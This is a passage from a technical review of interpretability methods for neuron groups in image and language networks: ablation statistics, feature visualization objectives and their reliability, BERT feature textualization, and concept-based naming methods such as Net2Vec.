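A p value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the groups were no different from random ones. Under that assumption, $2nF$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, which has a mean of $2n$. The p value depends on the number of groups as well as on $F$. For example, when $F$ is 1.2, the p value is about 0.18 with 20 groups and about 0.03 with 100. In ResNet-18, groups from whole-network weights have an $F$ of 1.42 and a p value of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Groups from layer-by-layer weights have a lower $F$, 1.29, but a much smaller p value, 4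 × 10⁻⁹, because there are more of them.

For the smaller networks, Hod and colleagues averaged the p values of the five copies and calculated how often five random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average that low. If the average is 0.2, for instance, the combined p value is 1/120, or about 0.008, so a result can be significant overall without being significant in any one copy.

Running many tests produces some false positives. The researchers limited them with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts $m$ p values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

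$$p_j\le \frac{0.05\,j}{m}$$

That value becomes the cutoff, chosen to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to at most 5%. Of the 80 p values, including those from tests based on synthesized images, 40 were at or below the cutoff of 0.025.

The chi-squared calculation assumes that the percentiles of different groups are independent, but they are not when the groups partition a layer. Suppose a layer is split into four groups of equal size, and one neuron accounts for nearly all the damage. Exactly one group contains that neuron, so every partition has one damaging group and three harmless ones. If the groups were independent, there would sometimes be no damaging group and sometimes two or more. In this example, the statistic therefore varies less than the calculation assumes, so the p values are too large and the test is too conservative.

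Dependence can also make p values too small, because pieces of the same cluster in different layers of a whole-network partition may tend to be important or unimportant together. Hod and colleagues don't measure either effect. A test could avoid assuming independence by randomly dividing every layer into groups of the original sizes, calculating the statistic for the whole partition, and repeating this many times. The p value would be the share of random partitions that score at least as high as the real one. This resembles the weight shuffling that Filan and colleagues used for the normalized cut, but it would take many more runs of the network.

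The false-discovery correction also assumes that the tests are independent, but importance and class range are measured from the same ablations, and the four partitions of a network divide up the same neurons. This dependence is unlikely to explain the smallest p values, such as 3 × 10⁻²³ for the importance of groups in VGG-16, but it could change whether borderline results count as significant, such as 0.021 for groups from layer-by-layer weights in the CIFAR-10 networks.

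### How large the difference is

Percentiles ignore the size of a difference. A group that costs 5.1 points ranks first if its random groups cost at most 5.0, and so does a group that costs 50. Hod and colleagues therefore report an effect measure as well:

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2x_i}{x_i+m_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the damage from group $i$ and $m_i$ is the mean damage from its random groups. If accuracy rises after the ablation, $x_i$ counts as zero. Each term lies between 0 and 2, and 1 means the group does as much damage as its random groups do on average. The plain ratio $x_i/m_i$ would be easier to read, but it is undefined if the random groups do no damage. When a term is near 1, its difference from 1 is about half the relative difference in damage, so 1.05 means roughly 10% more damage than random groups.

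Because no term can exceed 2, a few very damaging groups cannot make up for many weak ones. Consider ten invented groups:

| Groups | Damage relative to random groups | Percentile | Term in the effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⅓ times | 0.025 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 0.975 | 0.2 |

The Fisher statistic is 1.49, clearly above its chance value, while the effect measure is 0.68, clearly below. The effect measure is low because most groups do little damage. The groups do not do less damage in total, since the average of the ten damage ratios is exactly 1. Filan therefore describes the effect measure as a measure of the "typical" group.

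### Which networks have important groups

The table gives the importance results from Filan's dissertation. Each cell contains the Fisher statistic, followed by the effect measure.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 2.13; 1.123 | 2.05; 1.061 | 1.46; 0.883 | 1.69; 0.929 |
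| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29; 0.837 | 1.10; 0.814 | 1.73; 1.078 | 1.46; 0.939 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50; 0.682 | 1.15; 0.808 | 1.40; 0.926 | 1.56; 0.956 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54; 1.205 | 2.15; 1.168 | 1.89; 1.129 | 1.66; 1.063 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42; 0.926 | 1.29; 0.971 | 1.30; 0.979 | 1.31; 0.983 |

The Fisher statistic is significant in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception is the small convolutional network with groups from layer-by-layer weights. The effect measure is less favourable. It is above 1 by more than two standard errors in only five cases, and below 1 by more than two standard errors in six cases.

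VGG-16 has the clearest results, because both measures are high for all four partitions. The effect measure for groups from whole-network weights is 1.205, which would mean about one and a half times the damage of random groups if every group had the same damage ratio. The first version of the paper gave 1.245, which doesn't change the conclusion.

For the same kind of partition, the CIFAR-10 networks have a statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.682, almost the same as the values for the ten invented groups. Unusually many groups matter greatly, but the typical group matters less than a random one. We would expect this if the partition isolated a few necessary sub-tasks and left the remaining neurons in unimportant groups, but also if it merely separated strong neurons from weak ones. Neither measure distinguishes between these explanations.

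Both measures are also relative. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and removing its random groups lowers it by 0.1, the group counts as highly important, even though the network barely needs any of them. Anyone using the method to choose groups for closer study would therefore want to see the actual accuracy drops.

### No sign of groups for particular classes

The class-range results are mostly negative. Every effect measure in the main results is below 1, from 0.407 for the CIFAR-10 networks to 0.977 for ResNet-18. Ablating a typical group affects the classes more evenly than ablating random neurons does.

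Only two of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant, both for weight-based groups in the CIFAR-10 networks. The higher is 2.12, for groups based on whole-network weights, which have an effect measure of 0.407. A few groups therefore have an exceptionally uneven effect on the classes, while most have an unusually even one. The pattern also holds with 8 or 12 groups instead of 16. The statistic is 1.94 with 8 groups and 2.01 with 12, and the effect measure is below 0.4 in both cases.

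In VGG-16, the Fisher statistics for class range are between 0.49 and 0.70, well below the chance value of 0.98. This is surprising, because the groups in that network do more damage overall than random groups, and greater damage leaves more room for differences between classes. The important groups seem to do something useful for recognizing many classes, such as detecting a common texture or shape. Filan sees some tension between this result and the standard view that neurons detect features people would recognize, because some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others.

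The result doesn't rule out class-specific groups in such networks. Bau and colleagues found one in a VGG-16 network, where removing 20 neurons disrupted the recognition of ski resorts, but they had selected those neurons for their importance to that class. Spectral clustering receives no information about classes, so it may well split the neurons for one class among several groups.

### Whether the groups are only duplicates

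Ablation is particularly sensitive to the duplicate neurons mentioned in the previous section. Suppose a layer of 256 neurons contains four copies of a necessary neuron, and any one copy is sufficient. Removing a group that contains all four does great damage. A random group of 16 neurons contains all four only about once in 96,000 draws, so removing it almost always leaves a working copy. A partition that only grouped duplicates together would therefore appear to find important groups.

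The importance results support the first reply by Hod and colleagues, that correlation-based groups would score higher if duplicates explained the results. The weight-based groups have the higher Fisher statistic in four of the five networks for whole-network partitions, and in two of the five for layer-by-layer partitions. But duplicates have similar weights as well as similar activations, so their strongest connections lead to the same neurons, and clustering by weights will tend to group them too. The comparison would be more convincing if only one of the clustering methods could group duplicates.

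Their other reply relies on the CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or a weight penalty. The paper gives identical figures for these networks in the ablation and image-synthesis tests. Filan's dissertation, published two years after the paper's revised version, repeats the duplication.

The disputed figures probably come from the image test, because their standard errors are between 0.003 and 0.007. In the regularized networks, the standard errors of the effect measures range from 0.030 to 0.066 for importance, but only from 0.004 to 0.011 for how strongly a synthesized image excites a group. If so, the ablation results for the networks they describe have never been published. The figures would then even support the objection, since the Fisher statistics for correlation-based groups fall from 2.34 and 2.67 with regularization to 1.48 and 1.76 without it, as they would if redundancy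 had contributed to the scores.

Even if the figures were correct, some doubt would remain because the two sets of networks differ in more than redundancy. The unregularized networks are also more accurate, at 90.3% to 90.9% compared with 82.8% to 86.6%. And a network trained without dropout may still have backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

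A more direct test would be to ablate the members of an important group one at a time and in small subsets. If removing any single neuron does almost no damage but removing the whole group does a lot, the members can replace one another. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of six neurons, but this quickly becomes impractical for larger groups, since a group of 16 has 65,536 subsets. It has only 120 pairs, though, and testing these would reveal where two neurons compensate for each other.

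### What to put in place of the removed neurons

Setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove the information it carries. For example, a neuron that outputs 5 for every image can't help distinguish one image from another, but the next layer was trained with that 5 as an input, so replacing it with 0 may cause errors. Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a set of inputs, would leave this neuron unchanged and do no damage. Hod and colleagues used only zero ablation, so some of the groups they identified as important could contain neurons with large but uninformative outputs.

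For networks like theirs, however, some evidence favours zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods by ablating more and more neurons in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that zero ablation did significantly less damage. A plausible reason is that ReLU neurons often output zero anyway, so the rest of the network often received that value during training. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that zero was the better choice in networks trained with dropout, especially in the second layer, but that mean ablation sometimes did less damage in networks trained with a penalty on squared weights.

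Transformers, the networks behind current language models, behave differently because all their components read from and add to a shared set of values called the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that removing even an irrelevant component's usual contribution can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, zero ablation was so disruptive that a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise describes zero as an arbitrary value for these models, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

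*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, because any constant removes the information in the component. Any damage that a better constant would avoid therefore comes from the replacement, not the lost information. There is no formula for the best constant, but gradient descent finds values that do much less damage than zero or the mean.

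Ablating a group raises a further problem, because values that are plausible for each neuron alone can form an implausible combination. If, on every input, exactly one of two neurons is active, their outputs are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Zero ablation produces (0, 0) and mean ablation might produce (0.5, 0.5), neither of which occurs in normal operation. Resample ablation copies activations from a different input. If all the neurons in the group take their values from the same input, the network does produce that combination, although it may still conflict with the neurons outside the group.

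Comparing with random groups ablated in the same way doesn't remove these difficulties, because a random group may contain fewer neurons with large constant outputs, or fewer that normally vary together. A group that is important under both zero and mean ablation is therefore a safer candidate for closer study than one that is important under only one.

### When the rest of the network compensates

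A group can also get a low score because other parts of the network compensate for its removal while processing the same input, without any retraining. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for the attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. For each head, the researchers selected the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect, removed its contribution, and compared the loss of that effect with the actual change in the output. For many heads in later layers, the output changed by less than the lost effect. The compensation was incomplete, so an ablation would still show some damage, but less than the head's normal contribution.

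These experiments concern attention heads and whole layers of language models, so they don't show how much groups of channels in an image classifier compensate for each other. But they cast doubt on one assumption of the ideal case, that no other group carries out the same sub-task. If another group does, a group can have low importance even though the network uses it. For example, removing the three primary heads in GPT-2 small had only a small effect as long as their backups remained.

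Groups that stop at layer boundaries are especially likely to miss backup neurons. Hod and colleagues ablate each cluster one layer at a time, so they never ablate a neuron together with its backup in a later layer, even if the clustering algorithm put both in the same cluster. Shilov and colleagues' groups can span several layers, which avoids this restriction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backups by remeasuring a component's effect after removing the component it might replace. A researcher could do the same for groups of neurons by ablating them in pairs, but a network with 30 groups would need 435 runs, plus more to compare the results with random pairs.

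## Synthesizing an input that excites a whole group

Ablation measures what a network loses without a group, but it can't show whether the group's neurons respond to anything in common. Feature visualization can test this by synthesizing one image that excites the whole group. For a single neuron, the search changes the image to increase that neuron's activation. A group has one activation per neuron, so the researcher has to choose an objective, a function that combines the activations into a single number for the search to increase. Different objectives can produce very different images.

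### Four objectives and four images

Suppose a group has three neurons and there are only four possible images. The table shows the neurons' pre-ReLU activations and the values of four objectives, with each objective's highest value in bold. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares.

| Image | Activations | L1 norm | Sum | L2 norm | Minimum |
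|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 | **10** | 0 |
| B | (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 9 | 5.2 | **3** |
| C | (0, 5, 6) | 11 | **11** | 7.8 | 0 |
| D | (−6, −6, 0) | **12** | −12 | 8.5 | −6 |

Each objective selects a different image. The L1 norm is highest for D, but no neuron activates on D because ReLU would turn all three of its values into zeros. The sum is highest for C, on which two neurons activate. The L2 norm is highest for A, because squaring favours one large value over several moderate ones. The minimum is highest for B, the only image on which all three neurons activate, and B has the lowest L1 norm of the four.

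At each step of the search, the objective determines how much each neuron's gradient counts. The sum counts them all equally. The L2 norm counts each in proportion to the neuron's current value, so a neuron that is already strong gets stronger. The minimum counts only the weakest neuron. The L1 norm weights all neurons equally but pushes each one further from zero, so a neuron that starts slightly negative tends to become more negative. Using pre-ReLU values matters because a neuron whose pre-ReLU value is negative has zero gradient after ReLU, so the search would have no way to activate it.

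A more general objective assigns a weight $w_i$ to each neuron's activation $a_i(x)$ and maximizes the total:

$$\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x)$$

The weights define a direction in activation space. Equal weights give the sum, which selects C, while weights of (2, 1, 1) select A and weights of (−1, −1, 0) select D. A weighted sum suits groups in which some neurons belong more strongly than others, such as the factors described in a later section. Dividing the weighted sum by the L2 norms of the weights and the activations gives their cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the activations. With equal weights, cosine similarity selects B.

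The L1 norm is the highest total that weights of +1 and −1 can achieve:

$$\lVert a(x)\rVert_1=\max_{s_i=\pm1}\ \sum_i s_i\,a_i(x)$$

Maximizing this objective therefore means searching for the best image and the best combination of signs at the same time. Searching over both lets even unrelated neurons reach a high value, so the result means little without a comparison to random groups.

### Scoring a group without looking at the image

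Hod and colleagues used the L1 norm of the pre-ReLU activations. For a convolutional channel, they summed the absolute values at every position in its map. They ran the search for 100 steps, changing the pixels directly and adding no penalty for unnatural images. They randomly shifted and rescaled the image during the search, and padded and rotated it too for the ImageNet networks.

The search gives two measures of coherence. One is the value of the objective for the finished image, which they call the visualization score. If a single image can strongly excite every neuron in a group, they reason, the neurons probably detect or process related features. The other comes from showing the image to the network and calculating the entropy of its output:

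$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $j$. With ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. A low value suggests that the group is associated with a particular class.

Neither measure uses what the image depicts. Two groups could have the same visualization score even if one group's image shows stripes and the other's shows wheels. The paper prints a few of the images, but nobody has to look at them to obtain the scores. This makes the method automatic, but it leaves out the information that feature visualization was invented to provide.

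An image can also get a high visualization score without strongly affecting the whole group. One neuron with a very large activation can produce a high L1 norm by itself, as in image A, and so can neurons that the image strongly inhibits, as in image D. Hod and colleagues count negative values deliberately, as they do when they correlate neurons, but this makes a high score weaker evidence of a shared feature than the word "excite" implies.

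### Groups share features but rarely classes

The table gives the results for the visualization score. As in the ablation tests, each cell contains the Fisher statistic followed by the effect measure. Their chance values are about 0.98 and 1, respectively.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Correlations, whole network | Correlations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
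| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 1.32; 1.003 | 1.21; 1.024 | 1.34; 1.020 | 1.36; 1.026 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.10; 0.998 | 1.02; 1.004 | 1.09; 0.933 | 1.05; 0.925 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46; 0.871 | 1.00; 1.013 | 2.34; 1.327 | 2.67; 1.379 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72; 1.043 | 1.90; 1.076 | 1.83; 1.066 | 1.85; 1.056 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91; 1.061 | 2.23; 1.099 | 1.87; 1.046 | 2.01; 1.081 |

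The Fisher statistic is significant in 15 of the 20 cases. The exceptions are all four partitions of the small convolutional network and the layer-by-layer weight partition of the CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, both measures are above their chance values for every partition, a more consistent result than ablation gave. The differences are modest, though. If every group had the same advantage over its random groups, the effect measures for VGG-16 and VGG-19 would correspond to scores 9% to 22% higher.

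The entropy results are close to chance. The Fisher statistics range from 0.90 to 1.23, and only four of the 20 are significant, three of them for the multilayer perceptrons. An effect measure below 1 indicates coherence in this test, and the ImageNet values lie between 0.991 and 1.004. The clearest effects in the expected direction are 0.950 and 0.930, for correlation-based groups in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the same networks, groups based on whole-network weights have an effect measure of 1.124, which is in the opposite direction.

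Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups are coherent with respect to input features but not with respect to class, and the class-range results from their ablations agree. But the entropy test alone is weak evidence, because the synthesized images are unlike anything in the training data, and a network's confidence on such images may have little to do with what the group normally contributes.

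### Whether the choice of partition matters

Hod and colleagues' conclusion that all four partitions yield similar results fits the averages over networks, but not the CIFAR-10 networks. In those networks, correlation-based groups have statistics of 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for weight-based groups. The correlation-based groups' effect measures of 1.327 and 1.379 mean they score roughly twice as high as random groups, while the typical weight-based group scores about the same as its random groups or lower. The standard errors are at most 0.011, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

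The gap doesn't depend on the number of groups either. With 8 or 12 groups instead of 16, the Fisher statistics are between 2.60 and 2.73 for correlation-based groups and between 0.83 and 1.87 for weight-based groups. On ImageNet, however, groups from layer-by-layer weights have the highest statistic in every network. Which rule gives the higher statistic therefore depends on the network, and averaging over the networks hides this.

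Correlation-based groups have an advantage in this test because the grouping and the score use nearly the same quantity. For convolutional networks, the edge between two channels depends on whether the L1 norms of their maps vary together across real images, and the score adds up those same norms for a synthesized image. If two channels have large norms on the same photographs, at least one image gives both a large norm. A high score for such a group therefore partly repeats the information used to form it. Weight-based groups don't have this advantage, so their positive results on ImageNet are more informative.

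But the small convolutional networks show that correlation doesn't guarantee a high score. Their correlation-based groups have effect measures of 0.933 and 0.925, so the typical group scores below its random groups. One possible reason is that the edges use squared correlations and therefore also connect channels whose norms vary in opposite directions. The table shows three invented channels:

| Channel | Norm on image 1 | Norm on image 2 | Norm on image 3 |
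|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The squared rank correlation between P and Q is 1, the strongest possible edge, but their norms add up to 4 on every image. P and R have a squared correlation of only 0.25, but their total reaches 6 on the third image. The clustering algorithm would therefore group P with Q rather than R, although P and R would get the higher score. This conflict is less likely in a multilayer perceptron, where the correlation is computed on signed activations. If one neuron is strongly positive whenever another is strongly negative, both increase the L1 norm.

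The visualization score adds up activations, so differences in scale can also affect it, whereas rank correlation ignores how large the activations are. A group of neurons with large activations can score higher than its random groups without sharing any feature, and even a perfectly coherent group of weak neurons can score lower. One remedy would be to divide the group's score by the total that its neurons reach when each has its own best image. A ratio near 100% would mean that a single image excites every neuron almost as much as that neuron's own best image does. In the four-image example, the largest absolute values of the three neurons are 10, 6 and 6, a total of 22, and the best single image reaches 12, or 55%.

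Duplicate neurons are another concern, because an image that excites one of them excites them all. As argued in the previous section, the disputed figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or a weight penalty probably come from the image test. If so, the effect measures for correlation-based groups fall from 1.327 and 1.379 to 1.032 and 1.049 in those networks, where duplicates should be less common. For whole-network partitions, the gap between correlation-based and weight-based groups disappears, since weight-based groups have an effect measure of 1.033. Duplicates could then plausibly explain much of the strongest result in the table.

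### Neurons with opposite signs

Hod and colleagues also made pictures of groups by a simpler method, without synthesizing an input. For each neuron, they calculated the rank correlation between its pre-ReLU activation and each pixel across the test images, and arranged the correlations as a picture. Averaging these pictures over a group can fail because two neurons whose activations always move in opposite directions have opposite pictures, which average to a blank one.

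They solved this with a variant of an algorithm from Watanabe's *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (2018). Watanabe described each neuron by a list of its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs, and treated two neurons as having the same role if their lists were identical or exact opposites. The algorithm picks a neuron at random and adds up the cosine similarities between its list and every other neuron's. If the total is negative, it reverses every sign in the chosen neuron's list. Each reversal makes the lists more similar overall, so the algorithm can't loop forever.

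The version by Hod and colleagues goes through a group's neurons in order 20 times. Suppose three neurons have correlations of 0.8, −0.8 and 0.6 with the left half of an image and none with the right half. Their plain average for the left half is 0.2. The first neuron's cosine similarities with the others are −1 and 1, which add up to 0, so the algorithm leaves it alone. The second neuron's are −1 and −1, which add up to −2, so the algorithm reverses the sign of its correlations, and the average rises to 0.73. This makes the group's preference for the left half obvious, but the picture no longer shows that one neuron responds in the opposite way.

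Hod and colleagues used these pictures to identify the groups, mentioned earlier, that respond mainly to one half of the image in networks that add two digits. Such a network can process the digits separately at first, but it eventually has to combine them. Hod and colleagues explain that a single layer could do this with 100 neurons, each detecting one pair of digits. Each neuron could add two inputs, which are 1 when their digits are present, and subtract 1. It would then output 1 when both digits are present and 0 when only one is. Groups that specialize in one half should therefore be easiest to find in early layers, before the digits are combined, and the demonstration uses the first layer.

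Aligning the signs makes the members of any group look more alike, so the comparison with random groups is essential. Hod and colleagues applied the same procedure to four random groups for each real one, but judged the difference only by eye. The demonstration therefore illustrates coherence on a task with a known structure but adds little to the measurements on ordinary networks. Correlations with single pixels would also be less useful in deeper layers, where a neuron may respond to an object wherever it appears.

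### How far to trust synthesized images

The visualization score depends entirely on how a group responds to an artificial image, which may differ from how it responds to photographs. In one of the experiments introduced in the opening section, Geirhos and colleagues showed this by adding a circuit to a neuron that detects feathers. A small classifier in the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthesized images with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the feather signal for photographs and the signal of a neuron that detects doughnuts for synthesized images. The neuron still detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

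Another of their manipulations is more relevant to the score because it uses the size of the activations. Synthesized images usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each channel's output that is zero for every activation in the normal range and dominates the output for larger ones. All 512 channels in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy didn't change. A similar addition could raise a group's visualization score without affecting how the network classifies photographs.

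Hod and colleagues tested networks that nobody had tampered with, but unaltered networks also process the two kinds of image differently. Geirhos and colleagues add a theoretical argument that applies whether or not a network has been tampered with. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a researcher knows only which images produce these two extremes. For any other image, the safest guess is 5, which may be wrong by up to 5. They prove that knowing the function is a neural network doesn't allow a better guarantee. Of the kinds of function they studied, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input can be predicted reliably from their extremes.

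The proof also covers groups, because a neural network can compute the L1 norm of a group's activations as a single output. The maximum of that norm therefore guarantees nothing about how the group responds to ordinary images. One could calculate the norm for every image in a test set and check whether it is still higher for the group than for the random groups used as a comparison. A group that stands out only on artificial images would be a poor candidate for closer study. This check would not replace the synthesis, though, because a test set may not contain the features that excite the group most.

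### What people learn from the images

A person could still examine the images synthesized for the highest-scoring groups to find out what those groups respond to, but experiments on single channels suggest that this would help only a little. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people could predict which images excite a channel. With synthesized images as a guide, people were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs that strongly excite the channel, they were more accurate, faster, and more confident.

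In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that synthesized images helped people identify what causes a channel to activate, but had no special advantage over photographs or other alternatives. Supporters of feature visualization could argue that synthesized images should do better because photographs contain misleading coincidences. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, for example, while a synthesized image might isolate the eyes. To test this, the researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a channel, made two versions with a square covered in a different place in each, and asked people which version would excite the channel more. To answer, people had to know which part of the photograph mattered. They were right 60% of the time with no guide, about 67% with synthesized images,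 and 66% to 67% with photographs or other alternatives.

Those studies used one older network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 responses about nine networks and found that photographs were more helpful than synthesized images in every comparison. Synthesized images were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes) than for its ordinary counterpart, but still less helpful than photographs. The task was also as easy as possible because it used the most and least exciting images in the dataset. When the dataset images were slightly less extreme, accuracy with synthesized images for ResNet-50 fell almost to chance.

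None of these experiments tested groups. An image for a group could be clearer than one for a polysemantic neuron if the group's neurons share only one feature. It could also be harder to interpret, because the L1 norm allows different parts of the image to excite different neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with dataset examples. Screening groups for further study fits this advice, as long as researchers don't treat the score as proof that a group is specialized.

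### Newer ways to use and judge visualizations

Later work has extended input synthesis to more kinds of networks. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left vision transformers out of their tests of synthesized images because they knew of no generally accepted way to synthesize images for these networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* describes a single procedure for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers. It also uses activation maximization to generate adversarial examples, which show that an input can excite a neuron strongly without containing anything a person would recognize.

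Other researchers have tried to automate the human judgements in the experiments. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a model that predicts how well people will understand a neuron from the images that excite it most and least. The researchers are now trying to use these predictions during training to make networks easier to interpret.

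*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts the examples associated with a concept into numerical representations of their meaning and calculates four measures from them. Clarity measures how easily a person could see the examples' common theme, and polysemanticity measures whether they have several distinct meanings. The other two measure the similarity between concepts and the redundancy in a set of concepts. User studies tested whether clarity, polysemanticity and similarity match human perception. Unlike the score used by Hod and colleagues, these measures depend on what the examples show. The redundancy measure might help identify groups that consist mainly of duplicates.

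### Why the method is harder to use on text

Any grid of pixel values is an image, even if it looks strange. But a language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and most lists of numbers don't correspond to any word. A small gradient step from the embedding of "sofa" doesn't lead to another word. The search can either allow embeddings that match no word, which makes the result hard to read, or use only real text, which may exclude the inputs that excite the neurons most.

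Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, synthesized inputs that did not have to match any real word. They studied BERT, an older language model whose 12 layers each output 768 values for a word, and counted each value as a neuron. For each of 924 sampled neurons, they synthesized an input the length of one word and compared it with the real words in BERT's vocabulary. The synthesized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the most exciting real word for each neuron produced only 1.3, about 3% as much.

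The synthesized inputs didn't resemble words either. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, while "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the synthesized input was not the word that excited the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words, but they acknowledge that the search may instead have found adversarial inputs in a part of the space that real text never reaches.

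They then tried groups, with the average activation as the objective. This is equivalent to the sum, so unlike the L1 norm it gives no credit for inhibiting a neuron. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word excites most, either in absolute terms or relative to each neuron's maximum, and synthesized an input for that group. The table shows how often the original word was the nearest word to the result:

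| Neurons in the group | Absolute selection | Relative selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 67% |
| 450 | 53% | 65% |

The search can therefore recover a word from a large enough group, which it could almost never do from ten neurons. But the match is loose, since with 250 neurons and relative selection, the synthesized input had an average similarity of 0.207 to the original word, lower than the 0.33 between "sofa" and "pillows".

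Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in groups of 250 to 450 neurons. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they used each word to select a group of neurons and then recovered the word from that same group. A larger group may provide more information about the word that selected it, even if its neurons don't form a natural unit. When the search failed, they conjectured that the group didn't encode the word. If failures are interpreted this way, they can't count as evidence against the method. A fairer test would start with groups formed without reference to particular words, such as those from a partition, and compare the results with random groups.

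Baeumel and colleagues report that, in early experiments, constraining the search towards real words made the results more similar to words. An earlier method forced the inputs to be words. As with images, a readable result may then reflect the constraint more than the neurons. The search also has to run separately for every group, and Baeumel and colleagues consider it infeasible for very large language models.

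## Naming a group from the inputs that activate it

Ablation and image synthesis can flag a group as unusual, but they produce numbers rather than a description of what the group responds to. To get a description, researchers look for what the inputs that activate the group most strongly have in common, as *Network Dissection* and the explainer do for single neurons. For a group, they also need rules for which neurons belong together and which inputs count as the group's own. As with synthesized images, different rules select different inputs.

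### From a concept to its neurons

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from the name and searched for the neurons. They used the marked images from *Network Dissection*, in which 682 concepts have pixel-level markings. For each concept, they learned one weight for every neuron in a layer, so that the weighted neurons together would reproduce the area that people had marked:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x)>T_k\big]\right)$$

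Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of neuron $k$, and $T_k$ is its activation threshold, set as in *Network Dissection*. The bracket equals 1 where the map is above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the predicted area if this value is above ½, which happens when the sum is positive.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1.5 for a neuron that detects fur, 1 for one that detects muzzles and −2 for one that detects carpets. Where the fur and muzzle neurons are both active, the sum is 2.5 and the position counts as dog. Where the fur and carpet neurons are both active, the sum is −0.5 and the position doesn't count as dog, though it would have if only the fur neuron had been used.

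Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and tested them on another. They also trained classifiers that only had to decide whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image. The table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
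| Marking the concept's area | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Performance improved two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without labels. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or objects that covered less than 1% of the picture, because their weights were hard to learn. Most of the benefit came from a modest number of neurons. In the last convolutional layer, the overlap with the marked area peaked at 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

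The experiments also showed a weakness of judging neurons by their strongest inputs. The best single neuron for a concept had zero overlap with it on many images of that concept, often because the neuron's activation never passed the threshold. Its top-activating images look convincing because they don't include these failures.

None of this shows that the network uses the combined neurons as a unit, because the method finds the best available weights for any concept on the list, even one that plays no part in the network's task. The method also can't find a concept that nobody has marked.

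### Groups defined by shared images

FALCON, introduced by Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, replaces the marked images with captions from the web. It mainly studies the final layer of networks trained without labels. For a single neuron, it works as follows:

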